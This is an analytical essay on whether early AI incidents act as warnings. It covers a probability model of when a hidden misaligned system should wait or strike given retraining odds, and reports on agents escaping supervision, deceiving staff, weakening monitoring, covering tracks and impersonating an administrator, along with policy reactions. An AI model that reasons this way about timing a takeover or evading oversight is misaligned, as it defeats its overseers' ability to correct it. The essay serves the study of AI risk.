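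A treacherous turn requires a system to have a goal that people would want to correct, know that people would want to correct it, and hide it from anyone looking for it. The hardest requirement is judging correctly when it could win. A system that overestimated its chances would act too early and give people the warning that optimists expect.

Waiting is also risky for a hidden system, because developers regularly replace their models. Suppose the system would have a 5% chance of success if it acted now and a 90% chance in a year if it were still running. If the developer is 10% likely each month to retrain or replace it, it has a 28% chance of lasting the year. Waiting then gives it about a 25% chance of success, so waiting is the better choice. If the monthly chance is 30%, waiting gives it only about a 1% chance of success, and it would do better to act now. Frequent replacement therefore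 makes early, clumsy attempts more likely, although a system would lose little by waiting if it expected its successor to share its goals.

More than one system might be hiding. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of acting too early, the chance of at least one warning would be 88%. If better judgement reduced each system's chance to 1%, the chance of a warning would drop to 18%. Thousands of copies of the same model should count as roughly one system, because they would probably all reach the same decision.

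Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it, so they doubt that a warning would help much unless it persuaded people not to build one. The online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a later start to the AI takeover in their story would help only if people used the extra time to change course. In their view, governments could require laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, but a laboratory somewhere might still fill a suspicious order for a high enough price. An AI clever enough to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence, they argue, would almost surely be dangerous itself. If people somehow closed both routes, a superintelligence could still start a religion, or buy robots and build its own laboratory.

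Their argument depends on a superintelligence always finding another route. They reason that any channel that lets it do good also lets it do harm. That seems right, but some channels allow much less harm than others, or much slower harm. Starting a religion, for example, would probably take years and attract attention. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of such a superior opponent. They don't expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, and they would rather limit the power people give to AI systems than rely on making the systems' goals safe.

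### What the incidents of 2026 add

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such operations to increase substantially in the following months.

The July attack fits this description. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) notes that the agents reached the internet but did not move themselves off OpenAI's infrastructure. Optimists would expect this order, in which AI agents can escape supervision before they can survive without their developer.

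But events went against two of Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations. They expect a system to reveal its faults in low-stakes settings. In July, however, the test itself led to a break-in at another company. They also expect people to shut down a misbehaving system immediately, but on 27 June OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

The July agents are weak evidence about the treacherous turn either way. They were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were waiting for a chance to seize power. Other cases resemble a treacherous turn more closely. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes one in which Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking. A tool Anthropic was using to translate the model's internal activity into words showed it considering how to cover its tracks. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had tried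 to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring, according to a Financial Times report cited in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

These cases support the optimists in one respect, since the models attempted concealment before they could do it well enough to avoid discovery. The Mythos case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that developers can look inside a model. But models are now attempting the kind of concealment that a treacherous turn requires, and some attempts may have gone unnoticed.

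### How people explain warnings away

People also have to take a warning seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology found that people often dismissed early signs of lost control in commercial products as "glitches". After the July attack, Astral Codex Ten complained that some people call an obvious danger "speculative" until it happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. The attack showed that agents can act against their developer's intentions and do real harm, so that possibility is no longer speculative. It did not show that agents could cause a catastrophe, so that risk is still speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

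In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) considers the word "rogue" an unhelpful comparison with people, but he still finds the incidents it is used to describe worrying. He describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They impersonated its administrator by creating an account whose name differed only by a Cyrillic letter that looks like an "e". OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did.

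Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the July attack was new, and asks why it got so much more attention than earlier incidents. According to Attack Surface AI's *What Happened*, an anonymous OpenAI insider said related incidents had been "happening for a while". The July attack probably got more attention partly because it had an outside victim, which went public before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. A developer can treat a failure on its own machines as a technical problem without telling anyone else.

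### The reaction from July to December

The day after OpenAI accepted responsibility, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, calling the attack "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". Members of Congress were already proposing laws. Astral Codex Ten describes one bill that would make developers report critical incidents and undergo audits, and another that would require them to be able to shut down their AI systems quickly. It says it was too soon to credit the attack for either bill.

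Nvidia drew a different lesson and launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools, after Hugging Face had been unable to use the best closed models to defend itself. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance mainly as lobbying against limits on open models.

According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its AI training by the start of September. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe what happened next. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and made the same promise. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run competing companies, endorsed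 the essay but did not make similar commitments. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services had sued, claiming that companies coordinating a slowdown were breaking competition law.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release its newest, GPT-6.1 Astra. By 1 December, UK AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The pause can't have delayed OpenAI for long unless most of that model's training was already finished in September.

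The US government preferred voluntary measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would also override state laws. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On 29 September, President Trump, who had recently dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", signed an accord with the leaders of six companies.

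Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as one page long. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no provision for enforcement.

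Official inquiries continued through the autumn. On 30 September, METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. Baker Botts describes the FTC's investigation as part of the pressure some federal agencies have put on AI companies since the recent break-ins, most notably the July attack.

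AI then became an election issue. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though the question didn't separate fear of rogue AI from anger about data centres. Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, partly to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress.

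In late November, the lawyer Jonathan Tam reported in *United States* that none of the federal proposals had become law. The table shows the position in December.

| Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Requires safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Set up systems to certify AI evaluators and register auditors | Signed in September |
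| New York RAISE Act | Requires safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier AI law | Requires yearly independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Promises controls and outside audits | Voluntary |
| Federal practices for AI incidents | Advise developers to limit agents' access and protect monitoring | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Would set federal rules for the most capable models | Still under revision in the House |

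California's main law was in force before the July attack. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the European duty to report incidents like these has important limits and that similar ones could go unreported.

The July warning had the most effect on those who could act without anyone else's permission. OpenAI rebuilt its shutdown system, and Anthropic searched its old records. Congress had passed nothing after more than four months, though it often takes longer than that to legislate.

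Public attention had not faded by December, but new incidents had kept renewing it. Companies disclosed more break-ins in September and October, and OpenAI's September pause followed reports that its agents had probed government websites. Nobody can tell how long the July attack alone would have held people's attention. The earlier incidents suggest that people can react little to a single failure but find it harder to ignore several in quick succession with outside victims.

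But companies' support for strict rules may be fading. Lau and colleagues report that in October, Anthropic circulated a draft law that would have let the government ask a court to block a model only if the model was likely to soon cause a disaster that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden California's SB 53. After AI safety advocates attacked it, an Anthropic official said the company would reconsider the thresholds and change how the draft treated state laws.

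### How much time a warning would buy

Whether these responses are fast enough depends on how soon much more capable systems arrive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". On that schedule society would get many warnings, and even a slow legislature could act on some of them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which he and Kapoor published in May 2026, still favours making society more resilient over extraordinary restrictions. But they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, so more time might not produce better defences.

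Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's November forecast that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, will happen in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The article notes that many of the premises are hotly contested, and that even most people worried about such risks think they are more likely years than months away.

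The main new evidence is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is hard to reconcile with the company progressing about twice as fast. Their estimates may be too high, or something other than the work AI speeds up may be limiting progress.

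The study surprised some of the people who follow AI R&D most closely. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check whether anything is likely to slow the acceleration.

Suppose it would take two years, at the pace of progress before October 2025, to get from today's agents to a system that nobody could stop. The real distance is unknown, and benchmark scores don't directly measure it.

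| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Time until the system arrives |
|---|---|
| The same | 24 months |
| 1.9 times as fast | About 13 months |
| 5 times as fast | About 5 months |
| 10 times as fast | About 10 weeks |

OpenAI announced its new shutdown system 111 days after it accepted responsibility for the July attack. A delay of that length would be short enough in the first three rows, though only just in the third, and too long in the last. The Illinois audits would start in time only if progress slowed to its earlier pace.

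The pace could also change suddenly. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't mean they will stay gradual. A long run of mild incidents could give people false confidence about how much time they had left.

Faster progress inside companies also makes warnings harder for outsiders to see. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by the time of METR's study. If one of them misbehaved, the public would depend on Anthropic to notice and disclose it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.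 METR published that view on 5 November, almost four months later. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would by then have made about as much progress as it used to make in seven months.
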